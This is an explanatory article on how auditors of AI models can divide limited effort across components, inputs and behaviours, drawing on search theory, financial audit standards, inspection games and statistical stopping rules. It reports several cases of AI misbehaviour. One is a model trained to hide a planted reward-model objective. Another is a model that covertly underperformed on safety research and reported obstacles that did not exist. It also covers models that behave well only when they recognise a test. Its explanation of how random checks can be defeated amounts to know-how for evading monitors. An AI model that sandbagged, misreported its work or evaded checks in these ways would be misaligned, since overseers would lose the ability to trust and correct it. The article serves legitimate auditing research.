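# Allocating limited audit effort across an AI model's components, inputs and behaviours

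## What an audit searches, and why it cannot search everything

An audit of an AI model is a structured investigation that looks for behaviours the model's developers did not intend or do not know about. Most audited models are large language models, the networks behind chatbots and software agents. Developers train such a network by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its outputs on training examples look right, rather than by programming its behaviour line by line, so they cannot be sure how it will respond to other inputs. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an account of early automated audits at the AI company Anthropic, describes an audit as a systematic investigation of a model's "alignment-relevant propensities". Alignment means the fit between what a model does and what its developers intend. Sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users and agree with them, is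 one such propensity.

A behaviour counts as hidden if ordinary use and direct questions do not reveal it. It may appear only under rare conditions, or it may appear often but contradict the model's answers about itself. Auditors cannot look everywhere in the model under audit, called the target model. OpenAI acknowledges in a post on measuring alignment that exhaustive testing is impossible, because nobody can put a model into every environment it might meet. Every audit therefore covers only a sample, which someone has to choose.

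### From a sushi recipe to a hidden objective

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an exercise in which one group of researchers secretly planted a defective behaviour in Claude 3.5 Haiku and four other teams tried to find it. The people who plant a behaviour know what it is, so they can grade the auditors.

The defect concerned reward models, which are AI systems that score a chatbot's answers during training, in place of human judges. Training then pushes the chatbot towards answers with high scores. The researchers invented 52 mistakes that reward models might make, such as giving a high score to any recipe that contains chocolate. They used generated documents to teach Claude that reward models really make all 52 mistakes, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. Claude exploited the other five as well, which is good evidence that it had acquired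 a general objective of scoring well with reward models and not 47 separate habits. Further training stopped it from admitting this objective.

The auditors first noticed odd behaviour. The model put chocolate into a sushi recipe, which was strange but harmless, and when they asked why, it answered vaguely that chocolate adds depth of flavour. Some auditors then wrote the start of the model's reply themselves, as a private note, and the model's continuation sometimes included a reminder not to mention reward models. Questioning the model and writing the start of its reply are both black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs.

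The fastest team also used a white-box method, meaning one that reads or changes the model's internal activity. As a language model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers, called activations. Single numbers in those lists rarely match a concept that a person would recognise. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites each list in more readable terms. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes it as approximating an activation *x* by a fixed offset plus a weighted sum, *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …, where the *d*'s are directions from a large dictionary and nearly all the weights *f* are zero. Training brings the approximation close to *x* while keeping the number of non-zero weights small. The resulting directions, which auditors call features, often correspond to recognisable concepts.

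One researcher on the fastest team gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and browsed the features that became active. After 90 minutes the search had led to the training documents on reward-model mistakes. Anthropic's researchers later showed that switching the related features on and off controlled whether the model added chocolate to an omelette, so the features helped cause the behaviour. Repeating such a test over many features takes a lot of computation. Auditors can start with attribution, which takes less computation and estimates how much each component contributed to a particular output, and then run the switching test only on the best candidates.

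There are reasons to discount the 90-minute result somewhat. After an open-ended first phase, the organisers gave every team one of the 52 behaviours as a clue, which a real auditor would not have. A plain search of the training data for text similar to the same sentence also found the same documents, without examining the model's internals. That search failed when it started from the omelette recipe, while the features still pointed to reward models. Three of the four teams succeeded, and the one that failed was the only one without access to the training data. Anthropic warns that a real defect may not come from a small, tidy set of documents.

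### How large the three searches are

The recipe case involved everything that an audit searches: parts of the network, inputs to the network, and ways in which it might misbehave.

A component is any part of the network that auditors can examine separately, such as a layer, a feature, or an attention head, which is a unit within a layer that moves information between positions in the text. Google's Gemma 3 27B is an openly released model, small by 2026 standards. A configuration file posted on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face lists 62 layers with 32 attention heads each, for a total of 1,984 heads, few enough to test one by one. McDougall and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders at three places in every layer, with up to 256,000 features each, which gives up to about 48 million features (62 × 3 × 256,000). Different versions of these autoencoders aim for about 10 or 100 active features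 at a time, but which ones are active changes with the text.

The figure of 48 million depends partly on the tool. The smaller dictionaries in the same release, with 16,000 features each, give a total of about 3 million, and the researchers found features in different layers that stood for roughly the same concept. But if a behaviour depends on two features acting together, an auditor using the larger dictionaries would have about 10^15 pairs to check.

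Inputs are even harder to search exhaustively. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^20, or 10^100, different prompts of 20 tokens. Published models have larger vocabularies and accept longer prompts. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), on a model family from Meta, reports a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) reports a vocabulary of 256,000 and inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, so the number of possible full-length inputs has nearly 700,000 digits. Almost all of these strings are gibberish, but the rest are still too many to test. If only one 20-token prompt in 10^60 made sense, 10^40 would remain, and an auditor who had sent a billion prompts a second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10^27.

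The search is possible because many inputs can set off the same behaviour. A wide range of recipe requests could have exposed the chocolate, but other triggers are narrow. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes 56 models built for testing auditors, with planted behaviours of 14 kinds. Models with one of these behaviours give purely enthusiastic feedback to users who seem to work at Anthropic and treat everyone else normally. An auditor who never mentions an employer may talk to such a model for days without seeing the behaviour. The detection probability, which is the chance that an audit finds a given problem if it is there, therefore depends largely on how wide a range of inputs triggers the problem.

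Components and inputs have a size, but the list of behaviours has no natural end, because a behaviour is a description and people can always write another. Conditions make the list longer still, since the same misconduct may depend on who the user is, what the subject is, or which tools the model can use. There is also no natural unit for counting behaviours. Anthropic's planted defect counts as 52 behaviours if an auditor lists the symptoms, but as a single behaviour if the auditor has found the cause.

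Anthropic has said that the volume and complexity of potential behaviours far exceed what researchers can test by hand, and it built investigator agents in response. These are language models that run audits on their own, using tools to question or inspect the target model. Anthropic's openly available tool Petri works from seed instructions, short texts that each describe a scenario to try. An auditor model expands each seed into a multi-turn conversation with the target, and a judge model scores the transcript on a fixed set of dimensions.

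The seeds are in effect a list of suspicions, and the list keeps growing. Sheshadri and colleagues used 106 seeds with the first version of the tool. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 new scenarios, and the default set in Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* now has more than 170. Audit findings also add to the list. OpenAI reports that its auditor agents have caught models using other people's credentials to complete a task, and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. When such a finding exposes a gap in the company's standard tests, its researchers write a new test.

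### What an audit can spend

Auditors have a limited budget for searching spaces of these sizes, which they count in model queries, computation, expert hours, or days before release. A full default run of Petri, at up to 30 turns per seed, comes to more than 5,000 turns of conversation. Meridian Labs estimates that this takes a few hours and costs a noticeable amount of money. Auditors can trade one resource for another up to a point. For example, investigator agents replace expert hours with computation, and running many of them in parallel saves days.

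Outside testers tend to run out of time first. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that some testers were getting days with a new model, down from weeks. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects dates from published evaluations. METR, an independent evaluator, had two weeks with OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, had eight days with GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and the UK AI Security Institute received Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its launch.

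More money does not always help, because auditors can also run out of queries. According to Axios, researchers often share one capped connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach the cap. Developers auditing their own models face looser limits, and OpenAI describes the computation it gives its auditor agents as considerable. But developers still have limited time. Anthropic's alignment review before wider internal use of its Claude Mythos Preview lasted 24 hours, according to IST's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

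### Why the searches depend on each other

An auditor cannot give the searches of components, inputs and behaviours their own shares of the budget and run them separately, because the auditor can judge a component only on inputs that activate it, and can judge an input only against a behaviour that somebody thought to score.

In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues tested a sparse autoencoder tool on target models derived from Llama 3.3 70B. The tool read only layer 50 of the 80 layers, on 50 generic prompts. For a model with a planted opposition to AI regulation, features related to AI governance and oversight were among the most active, and the investigator agent used them to identify the planted behaviour. But the tool cannot list a feature that none of the 50 prompts activates, so the auditor cannot tell whether a missing feature is harmless or the prompts just didn't include its trigger.

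The same study illustrates the second half, since its investigator agent's results depended heavily on which scenarios someone had written beforehand. Petri's default seed scenarios at the time dealt largely with opportunities for high-stakes sabotage. With Petri's transcripts, the agent identified models with a planted habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them. For a planted behaviour concerning animal welfare, it succeeded in 37 runs with the transcripts and 60 without them.

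OpenAI ran into this with a behaviour that nobody had planted. From 20 August 2026, its researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra abandoned working solutions and reported nonexistent obstacles when they used it for safety research. The company's monitors did not flag this as misalignment, according to the report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. Models also fail at tasks for ordinary reasons, so a single transcript proves little. OpenAI therefore built pairs of coding tasks on technically identical code. Only the names, comments and documentation differed, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like work on making models more capable, according to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Astra completed about 10% of the hidden grading items in the safety version and about 16% in the other.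 An auditor would have learned nothing from either prompt alone, but the comparison became informative once people had a suspicion to test.

A test input can also change the behaviour it is meant to measure, because a model may act differently when it recognises that it is being tested. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. Transformer, a publication covering AI, reported in September 2026 that Astra's written reasoning mentioned being tested far more often than its predecessor's had, and that the outside evaluator Apollo Research thought its own tests of the model were much less useful as a result. OpenAI found that models that reason a lot about the test itself heeded warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. An auditor who suspects evaluation awareness therefore cannot assume that the model behaves better in tests and that its true rate of misconduct is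 higher than the measured one.

### Order, depth and stopping

Auditors with a fixed budget have to decide what to examine first. They often do this by triage, a quick initial ranking that determines which items get a thorough inspection. They also have to decide how far to pursue each item before moving on. This is a choice between breadth (a little effort in many places) and depth (a lot in a few), and auditors disagree about it. Finally, they have to decide when they have enough evidence, if possible by a stopping rule set in advance rather than by the release date.

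Once auditors have the risk and detection probability for each item, they can use mathematical theory to calculate how to divide their effort and how much reassurance a search that found nothing should give. They cannot get those numbers from the theory, but experiments can supply some of them. On real networks, researchers can check whether a ranking of components or inputs that takes little effort to produce agrees with one that takes much more. On models with planted behaviours, they can measure detection probability directly, though only for defects they know how to plant. Records of real audits show what auditors chose under deadlines and what they found, but seldom what they missed. Rules can set a minimum level of effort or require more where the stakes are higher, but a developer can meet such a minimum without anyone knowing whether it was enough to find the problem.

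## Theory: dividing a fixed budget by risk and chance of detection

The mathematics of dividing search effort began during the Second World War, when the mathematician B. O. Koopman and his colleagues in a US Navy research group studied how to find hostile submarines with limited resources. L. D. Stone later gave the theory a rigorous form in *Theory of Optimal Search* (1975). Richardson (1986), in *Search Theory*, lists some of its uses, including the 1966 search for a hydrogen bomb lost off the coast of Spain. An auditor can apply the theory by treating behaviours as areas of sea and audit hours as patrol time.

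### How the chance of detection grows with effort

Braga (1974), in *An Introduction to Search Theory*, derives Koopman's basic formula for a searcher who moves at random through an area. Each short stretch of the searcher's track has a small chance of passing close enough to the target, and it helps only if all the earlier stretches missed. The detection probability *D* therefore grows at the rate λ(1 − *D*), where λ measures how fast the search covers the area. After *x* hours this gives

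*D* = 1 − e^(−λ*x*).

With λ = 0.05, the detection probability is about 5% after one hour, 63% after 20 hours and 86% after 40. Each hour adds less than the one before, because the searcher spends more of it on ground already searched. Braga calls the formula conservative, since a searcher who swept in parallel lines without gaps or overlaps would do better.

An audit that sends random prompts follows nearly the same curve. Suppose one prompt in 2,000 triggers a behaviour. The chance that *n* prompts all miss it is (1 − 1/2,000)^*n*, which is very close to e^(−*n*/2,000). If an investigator agent sends 100 prompts an hour, λ is 100/2,000, or 0.05 per hour. λ rises if more prompts trigger the behaviour or the agent works faster, and it halves if a judge model overlooks half of the triggered cases.

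### The marginal-value rule

Let *p* be the prior probability that the target model has a certain behaviour, meaning the auditor's estimate before the search, and let *s* be its severity if it is there. Search theorists have a counterpart to severity: in a model by Iida (1984), the searcher receives a different reward for a find in each box. The expected severity of what an audit finds is the sum, over all behaviours, of *p*·*s*·(1 − e^(−λ*x*)). A little more time on one behaviour adds value at the rate

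*p*·*s*·λ·e^(−λ*x*),

which is its marginal value. If two behaviours have different marginal values, the auditor gains by moving time from the lower to the higher. The gains stop only when the marginal value is the same, say μ, wherever the auditor spends any time. A behaviour whose marginal value is below μ before anyone has looked at it gets no time at all. The others each get (1/λ)·ln(*p*·*s*·λ/μ) hours.

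Richardson proves a general version of the rule in which μ is the minimum value an hour of effort must have. The planner adds hours to each behaviour until the next hour would be worth less than μ, then adjusts μ until the total matches the budget. A computer can do this quickly for a long list of behaviours.

The table applies the rule to three invented behaviours and a budget of 40 hours. Behaviour A might be covert sabotage, B flattery that misleads users, and C a minor quirk.

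| Behaviour | *p* | *s* | λ | Risk (*p*·*s*) | Marginal value at the start | Hours | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 100 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.1 | 27.6 | 75% |
| B | 0.3 | 5 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 12.4 | 92% |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0% |

The auditor starts with B, which has the highest marginal value. After about 5.5 hours without a find, B's marginal value has fallen to 0.1, which is A's starting value. From then on, A gets four of every five hours because its λ is a quarter of B's, so its marginal value falls more slowly. When the budget runs out, both marginal values are 0.025. An hour on C would be worth at most 0.01, less than the auditor would lose by taking that hour from A or B. C becomes worth examining only after about 63 hours, 46 on A and 17 on B.

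### Why risk alone gives a different answer

Many auditors already set priorities by risk. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes a model of internal auditing in which auditors set priorities by the organisation's risk profile rather than rotating through its business units in a fixed order. Risk in this sense is the product *p*·*s*, which leaves out λ, the rate at which effort produces findings.

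In the example, A has the highest risk, but an auditor who spent all 40 hours on it would find an expected severity of only 1.73, compared with 2.44 for an even split among the three behaviours and 2.87 under the marginal-value rule. Where the auditor starts matters even more if time is short, because five hours on B would yield 0.95 and five hours on A only 0.44.

Risk is still a fair guide if the auditor divides the hours in proportion to it instead of working down a ranked list. This gives 2.80, nearly as much as the best division. Braga's own example shows the same pattern. A target lies in one of four equal areas, with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and the searcher has two hours. Searching only the likeliest area finds the target 35% of the time, an even split 39%, and a proportional division 44%. The best plan reaches 45.5% and spends no time on the fourth area.

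A good plan can therefore ignore a place where the problem may well be. If the auditor finds nothing in the 40 hours of the first example, A's probability falls from 2% to about 0.5% and B's from 30% to about 3.5%. C stays at 10% and is now the most likely to be present. Leaving C unexamined was still right because its severity is low, but the auditor should report that nobody looked for it.

The order of work also protects the auditor against a shortened deadline. Hong (2022) points out in *On several properties of uniformly optimal search plans* that a plan of this kind still maximises the detection probability if someone cuts the budget halfway through. The auditor in the example can therefore begin with B and bring in A after 5.5 hours without knowing the final budget. In practice, though, switching between two investigations takes time, and Richardson lists accounting for that time among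 the problems that theorists had not solved in general.

### The audit risk model

Financial auditors have a related formula, which starts from the assurance they want and works back to the effort they need. The PCAOB's *AS 1101* (2010), a standard from the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies, defines its terms. Inherent risk is the susceptibility of an item in the accounts to a serious misstatement before anyone considers the company's controls. Control risk is the chance that those controls fail to prevent or catch the misstatement in time. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses it as well. In its simplest form the model multiplies them:

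audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk.

The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, on sampling, works through an example with an acceptable audit risk of 5%. Inherent risk is at its maximum of 100%, and the controls would catch about half of misstatements, so control risk is 50%. The auditor can then accept a detection risk of 10%. The standard divides that 10% between broad comparisons of the figures and detailed tests of individual items. If the comparisons would miss 30% of the misstatements that reach them, the detailed tests may miss about 33% of those the comparisons missed, because 0.30 × 0.33 is about 0.10.

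For an AI model, inherent risk corresponds to the chance that training produced the behaviour. Control risk is the chance that the developer's own tests and monitors fail to catch it, and detection risk is 1 − *D*, or e^(−λ*x*). Suppose the developer's controls would catch half of all problems of each kind. If the auditor accepts a 1% risk of missing B, detection risk must be at most 0.01/(0.3 × 0.5), or 6.7%, which takes 13.5 hours. A is 20 times as severe as B, so the auditor might accept only a 0.05% risk of missing it, which requires a detection risk of 5% and takes about 60 hours. C is a fifth as severe as B, so the auditor might accept a 5% risk of missing it, which requires no hours.

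Meeting these targets would take more than 73 hours in total, so an auditor with 40 cannot do it. The marginal-value rule would make the best use of the 40 hours, but only the audit risk model shows the shortfall. In that model, the developer could also narrow the gap by improving its controls. If they missed only a quarter of the problems like A, the auditor could reach the same audit risk for A in 46 hours instead of 60.

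How much of this applies to AI audits is unsettled. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) leaves to future work how principles from finance, healthcare and other fields with established audits can inform AI auditing. The division of labour between developer and auditor seems to apply well, as does the advice in AS 2315 that auditors should individually examine any item that could exceed the tolerable misstatement by itself, instead of leaving it to a sample. For an AI audit, that would mean investigating each potentially catastrophic behaviour separately.

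The multiplication is easier to get wrong. The PCAOB defines the risk for detailed tests as the chance of missing a misstatement that earlier checks have also missed, and an AI auditor may not know that number. Suppose experiments show that an auditor misses 10% of all problems, and that the developer's controls miss 50%, including all of the auditor's 10%. The auditor then misses 20% of the problems that get past the controls, so audit risk is 50% × 20%, or 10%. Multiplying 50% by 10% would wrongly give 5%. Such an overlap is plausible when the auditor and the developer use the same test scenarios, or when the target model recognises both sets of tests.

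Accounts also have a unit, money, and a finite list of recorded items, but auditors still have to check for items missing from the list. AS 2315 notes that auditors cannot find unrecorded sales by sampling the recorded ones, and suggests starting from another source, such as shipping documents. An AI auditor who works from a list of suspected behaviours has the same problem, and could look for unlisted behaviours in transcripts of ordinary use.

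### When the numbers are guesses

To apply the marginal-value rule, an auditor needs *p*, *s* and λ for every behaviour. Auditors of AI models often have to guess all three, whereas submarine hunters could measure how well their instruments worked, and mathematicians usually assume that λ is known.

Moderate errors in *p* have little effect on the allocation, because the number of hours depends on the logarithm of *p*. If the auditor had put A's probability at 1% or 4% instead of 2%, A would have got 24.8 or 30.4 hours instead of 27.6. A tenfold error is more serious. At 0.2%, A would get only 13 hours, B would get 20, and C would get the remaining 7. Auditors can use sensitivity checks like these to find out which disagreements would change the plan and ignore the rest.

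An error in λ is more dangerous, because it may hardly affect the best plan while leaving the auditor far too confident of detection. If A's true λ were 0.005, perhaps because its trigger was ten times rarer than the auditor thought, the best plan would still give A about 21 hours. But an auditor who spent 27.6 hours on A, expecting a detection probability of 75%, would actually have had a 13% chance.

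Estimating *p* involves guesswork that better mathematics cannot remove. In *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability*, Hong (2026) distinguishes the detection probability a planner calculates from the true one, which depends on the target's actual location. In the paper's examples, a plan that is best by the planner's estimates has a lower true detection probability than another plan. No planner can maximise the true probability at every moment without knowing where the target is.

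The same paper considers what to do when experts disagree. Planners usually average the experts' probabilities and make one plan from the result, but they could instead make a plan for each expert and average the plans. The first method is always at least as good when judged by the averaged probabilities. In Hong's example, where one expert is 99% sure of the right place, averaging the plans gives a higher true detection probability because the final plan reflects more of that expert's confidence. If that expert had been wrong, averaging the plans would have given a lower one. An audit team cannot know in advance whether a confident expert is right, so it might calculate both plans and look most closely at the behaviours on which they differ.

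Severity is also hard to set, because sabotage, flattery and leaked personal data have no common scale. Because the rule uses only the product *p*·*s*, a tenfold disagreement over severity has the same effect as a tenfold disagreement over probability. If A's severity were 10 instead of 100, A would get 13 hours, and if it were 1,000, A would get 37. Developers have done little to settle such questions. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria, and all twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. A team that cannot agree on a scale can reserve a minimum number of hours for the gravest behaviours and apply the rule to the others, but choosing that minimum also requires a judgement about severity.

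The formula also assumes that every hour is worth less than the one before. De Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, found this exponential form realistic for many military searches but unsuitable for some other uses, and extended Koopman's theory to other forms. But an audit may need long preparation before it can find anything. With a budget of 12 hours, the rule would assign about five hours to A. If the auditor needed ten hours to build a realistic test environment for A, those five hours would be wasted, and it would be better to spend all 12 on B. Long preparation therefore favours depth, because the auditor should either complete it or leave the behaviour alone.

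### Unlisted behaviours and shared causes

A behaviour that nobody has thought of has no row in the table, so its prior probability is effectively zero. Hong proves that, under certain conditions, a searcher who follows the best plan for long enough will almost certainly find the target even if the priors were badly wrong, but the proof requires a nonzero prior for the true location. An auditor who spends more hours on A, B and C will find a fourth problem only by luck.

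The usual reply is to reserve a share of the budget for open exploration, in which auditors follow up whatever looks odd. They can estimate how large that share should be by adding a row for "something not on the list". With *p* = 0.2, *s* = 10 and λ = 0.02, exploration would get about 8 of the 40 hours. These three numbers are guesses too, and very rough ones, but writing them down lets colleagues dispute them. Without such a row, exploration tends to get whatever time is left over. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks.

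In classical search theory, there is one target in one place, so failing to find it in one area makes it more likely to be in another. An AI model can have several behaviours of concern at once. The allocation rule still works in that case, as long as work on one behaviour cannot uncover another. That condition can fail when behaviours share a cause, because investigating one may reveal others. In Anthropic's exercise with the planted objective, for example, adding chocolate to a sushi recipe was one of 52 symptoms of that objective.

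Suppose that whenever A is present it comes with C, the harmless quirk, and that an auditor who finds C in such a model can trace it back to A half of the time. An early hour on C is then worth (0.1 × 1 + 0.02 × 100 × 0.5) × 0.1, or 0.11. That is slightly more than an early hour on A, and eleven times the value of C considered alone. It can therefore make sense to look for an easily found symptom of a serious problem before the problem itself, but the auditor has to suspect the connection first. Under AS 2315, financial auditors who discover fraud ordinarily have to consider wider implications than if they had discovered an error, because an intentional misstatement is a sign that there may be others. An AI auditor who finds signs of concealment has a similar reason to raise the priors for other problems and reallocate the remaining hours.

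### When the target responds to the plan

So far, the problem's location has not depended on what the auditor does. Dambreville and Le Cadre (2001), in *Distribution of continuous search effort for the detection of a target*, note that Koopman's approach, with its fixed prior, rules out a target that reacts to the search. A model with evaluation awareness may be such a target if it behaves well where it expects inspection and misbehaves elsewhere. The model need not have planned this, since misconduct may have survived elsewhere if training penalised it only in recognisable tests.

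In *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, the US Securities and Exchange Commission warns financial auditors against concentrating on the risk of error and overlooking fraud. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. At the higher levels, auditors spend more effort and take less on trust, in order to rule out deception as well as error.

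This case can be modelled as an inspection game, which theorists developed for arms control in the 1960s. An inspector with limited means of inspection faces a player who may gain by breaking a rule. The inspector wants to deter violations and, according to Avenhaus's *Applications of Inspection Games* (2004), to detect any that still happen as early and with as high a probability as possible.

Choosing at random what to check can reduce the damage from misconduct, as a small example shows. Each day a reviewer can check either a model's coding work, where undetected misconduct would do 30 units of damage, or its research work, where it would do 20. A check always catches misconduct. If the reviewer always checks coding, a model that knows this can misbehave in research and do 20 units of damage. If the reviewer tosses a coin, the model can do the most damage by misbehaving in coding, where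 it escapes detection half the time and does 15 units on average. If the reviewer checks coding with probability 60% and research otherwise, the expected damage is 12 in either place (0.4 × 30 and 0.6 × 20). No other split brings the worst-case expected damage below 12.

Under the best random plan, the reviewer still checks more dangerous work more often, and may not check some work at all. For example, if misconduct in a third kind of work could do only 5 units of damage, the reviewer would not check it, because a model that moved its misconduct there would do less harm than the 12 units it could do elsewhere.

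Random checks may also deter misconduct. Suppose the model gains *g* if its misconduct goes unnoticed and loses *c* if it is caught. Misconduct then has a negative expected gain once the probability of a check exceeds *g*/(*g* + *c*), which is 20% if the loss is four times the gain. The mathematician Bernhard von Stengel has described how an inspector can induce legal behaviour by committing to a random strategy, as long as some inspections remain. No inspections remain if the audit ends on the day of release, which is a reason to save part of the budget for checks on the model in use. Whether an AI model weighs such odds at all is an open question, so an auditor would be unwise to count on deterrence, but the argument for using random checks to catch misconduct doesn't depend on it.

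Random checking depends on the model being unable to tell which sessions the auditor will check. If the model recognises 80% of the checks and behaves well in them, a checking rate of 40% is no more effective than one of 8%. Randomising the dates of tests helps little if the tests look artificial. If a reviewer instead samples sessions at random from ordinary use after the work is finished, the input contains nothing that would reveal the check. Such a sample can still miss rare misconduct, so auditors also need deliberate tests for the most serious behaviours. They can use the random sample to estimate how often misconduct occurs across all sessions and base a stopping rule on that estimate.

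## Theory: when to stop, and what a clean result shows

Suppose an auditor samples 2,000 of a model's sessions at random, checks each for misconduct and finds none. The model may never misbehave, or it may misbehave too rarely to be caught in 2,000 sessions. A short calculation gives the highest rate of misconduct that is still plausible.

### The zero-failure bound

If misconduct occurs in a share *p* of sessions, the chance that *n* independent sessions are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or about e^(−*np*). This chance falls to 5% when *np* equals ln 20, which is about 3. If the true rate were above 3/*n*, a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance, so statisticians put the rate below 3/*n* with 95% confidence. For 2,000 clean sessions, this bound is 0.15%. The bound for 99% confidence is 4.6/*n*, or 0.23% for the same 2,000 sessions.

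The bound gives only limited assurance for a model with many users. At a rate of 0.15%, a model that handles a million sessions a day would misbehave in 1,500 of them.

The bound also holds only if the trials are independent and the auditor draws them from the same mix of inputs that the model meets in use. If the 2,000 sessions were 20 variants of each of 100 scenarios, and the scenario alone decided whether the model misbehaved, the auditor would effectively have 100 trials and a bound of 3%. The judge must also recognise misconduct when it occurs. If the judge misses half of all cases, the bound doubles from 0.15% to 0.3%.

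Finally, the auditor has to count every trial. One failure in 2,000 trials raises the bound to about 0.24%, so an auditor who dismisses a failure as a fluke and starts a new count will report too low a figure. If the developer fixes the fault, the count restarts from zero, because the earlier trials tested a different model.

### Types of failure that nobody has seen yet

Most audits find something, and the auditor then wants to know how much else there is to find. In 1953 the mathematician I. J. Good, building on work by Alan Turing, published a way to estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a new type. The Good–Turing estimate is the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations.

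Suppose 2,000 sessions contain 40 failures of 15 types, with at most one failure per session, and eight of those types occur only once. The chance that the next session shows a new type of failure is then about 8/2,000, or 0.4%. This estimate comes from treating each session in turn as if it had come last. A session would then have shown a new type only if its failure was of a type found in none of the other 1,999, which is true of eight sessions.

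Böhme (2018) brought this estimate into software testing in *STADS*. He ran a fuzzer, a program that feeds other software huge numbers of semi-random inputs, on an image library for a week. The types here were paths, or distinct routes through the library's code. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the fuzzer had taken 447 paths exactly once, so the estimated chance of a new path on the next input was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 such paths remained and the estimate was 0.8 in a million. The fuzzer's standard display showed the time since the last new path, which was 18 minutes at 12 hours and 31 seconds at 24 hours. A tester who relied on that display would have thought discoveries were speeding up.

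No input crashed the library during that week. A crash would have counted as a new type, so the chance of any new type is an upper limit on the chance of a first crash. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) recommends the estimate when a long test has exposed no error. An AI auditor could do something similar by sorting all of a model's behaviour, including harmless behaviour, into types, though the result would depend on how finely the auditor sorted it.

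A related formula estimates the total number of types from those seen once or twice. It was less reliable in Böhme's example. At 12 hours it gave an estimated total of about 6,370 paths, but after a week the fuzzer had found 5,392 and the estimate had dropped to 5,408. The formula assumes independent sampling, but the fuzzer chose inputs based partly on earlier results, which may explain the error.

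Small samples are another problem. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee that, with probability 1 − γ, the Good–Turing estimate is wrong by at most 1/*N* + 2.42·√(ln(4/γ)/*N*) after *N* observations. With 2,000 sessions and 95% confidence, this margin is about 11 percentage points, so under this guarantee the true value in the example could be nearly 12% even though the estimate is 0.4%. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the estimate to deployed machine-learning systems by also counting situations where the developer has some examples, but too few.

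### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

Auditors often look at results as they arrive and stop when the evidence seems strong enough. The usual statistical tests are not valid when used this way. A p-value is the probability of getting results at least as bad as those observed if the model meets the required standard. An auditor who looks only once, and rejects the model if the p-value is below 0.05, will reject a sound model 5% of the time.

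Each extra look at a growing set of results gives the p-value another chance to fall below 0.05 by luck. In a standard two-sided test with equally spaced looks, the false-alarm rate is about 14% after five looks and 19% after ten. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) points out that an auditor who keeps looking for long enough is certain to reject a sound model.

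### Betting against the model

The auditor can instead treat the audit as a bet against the claim that the model is sound. Suppose the model must answer at least 90% of questions correctly, and the auditor suspects that its accuracy on some topic is only 60%. The auditor starts with a stake of 1. After each answer, the auditor multiplies the stake by the probability of that outcome at 60% accuracy, divided by its probability at 90% accuracy. A wrong answer multiplies the stake by 0.4/0.1, or 4, and a correct answer by 0.6/0.9, or 2/3.

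If the model's accuracy is exactly 90%, the bet is fair, because 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1. If its accuracy is higher, the auditor loses money on average. The auditor declares a failure mode when the stake reaches 20. If the model is at least 90% accurate, this happens at most 5% of the time. Otherwise, an auditor who stopped at 20 would expect to finish with more than the starting stake of 1, which is impossible when the bets are fair or unfavourable. The 5% limit holds however often the auditor checks the results. Statisticians call such a stake an e-process.

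Two failures in a row bring the stake to 16, and a third brings it to 64, so the audit could end after three questions. If the true accuracy is 60%, the auditor will need 10 to 14 answers on average.

With this simple bet, the stake tends to shrink if the model's accuracy is 80%, even though that is still below the standard, because the auditor bet that the model was much worse. The auditor can avoid this by estimating the failure rate from earlier answers and adjusting the bet before each new answer.

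The other weakness is that the model's early correct answers use up most of the stake. After ten correct answers it is about 0.017, and three failures in a row would raise it only to 1.1. An auditor who expects to take a while to find the weak spot can split the initial stake among many bets that start at different points, so that some of it remains when the failures begin.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) uses such bets to turn Good's question into a stopping rule. The auditor bets that the chance of a new type of failure is below some ceiling. With a ceiling of 10%, a moderate bet multiplies the stake by 1.05 after a session without a new type and by 0.55 after a session with one. The method combines many bet sizes and starting points, and the auditor stops when the resulting upper bound on the chance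 of a new type falls below the ceiling. This works because that chance can only fall as the list of known types grows, so evidence from earlier sessions stays valid.

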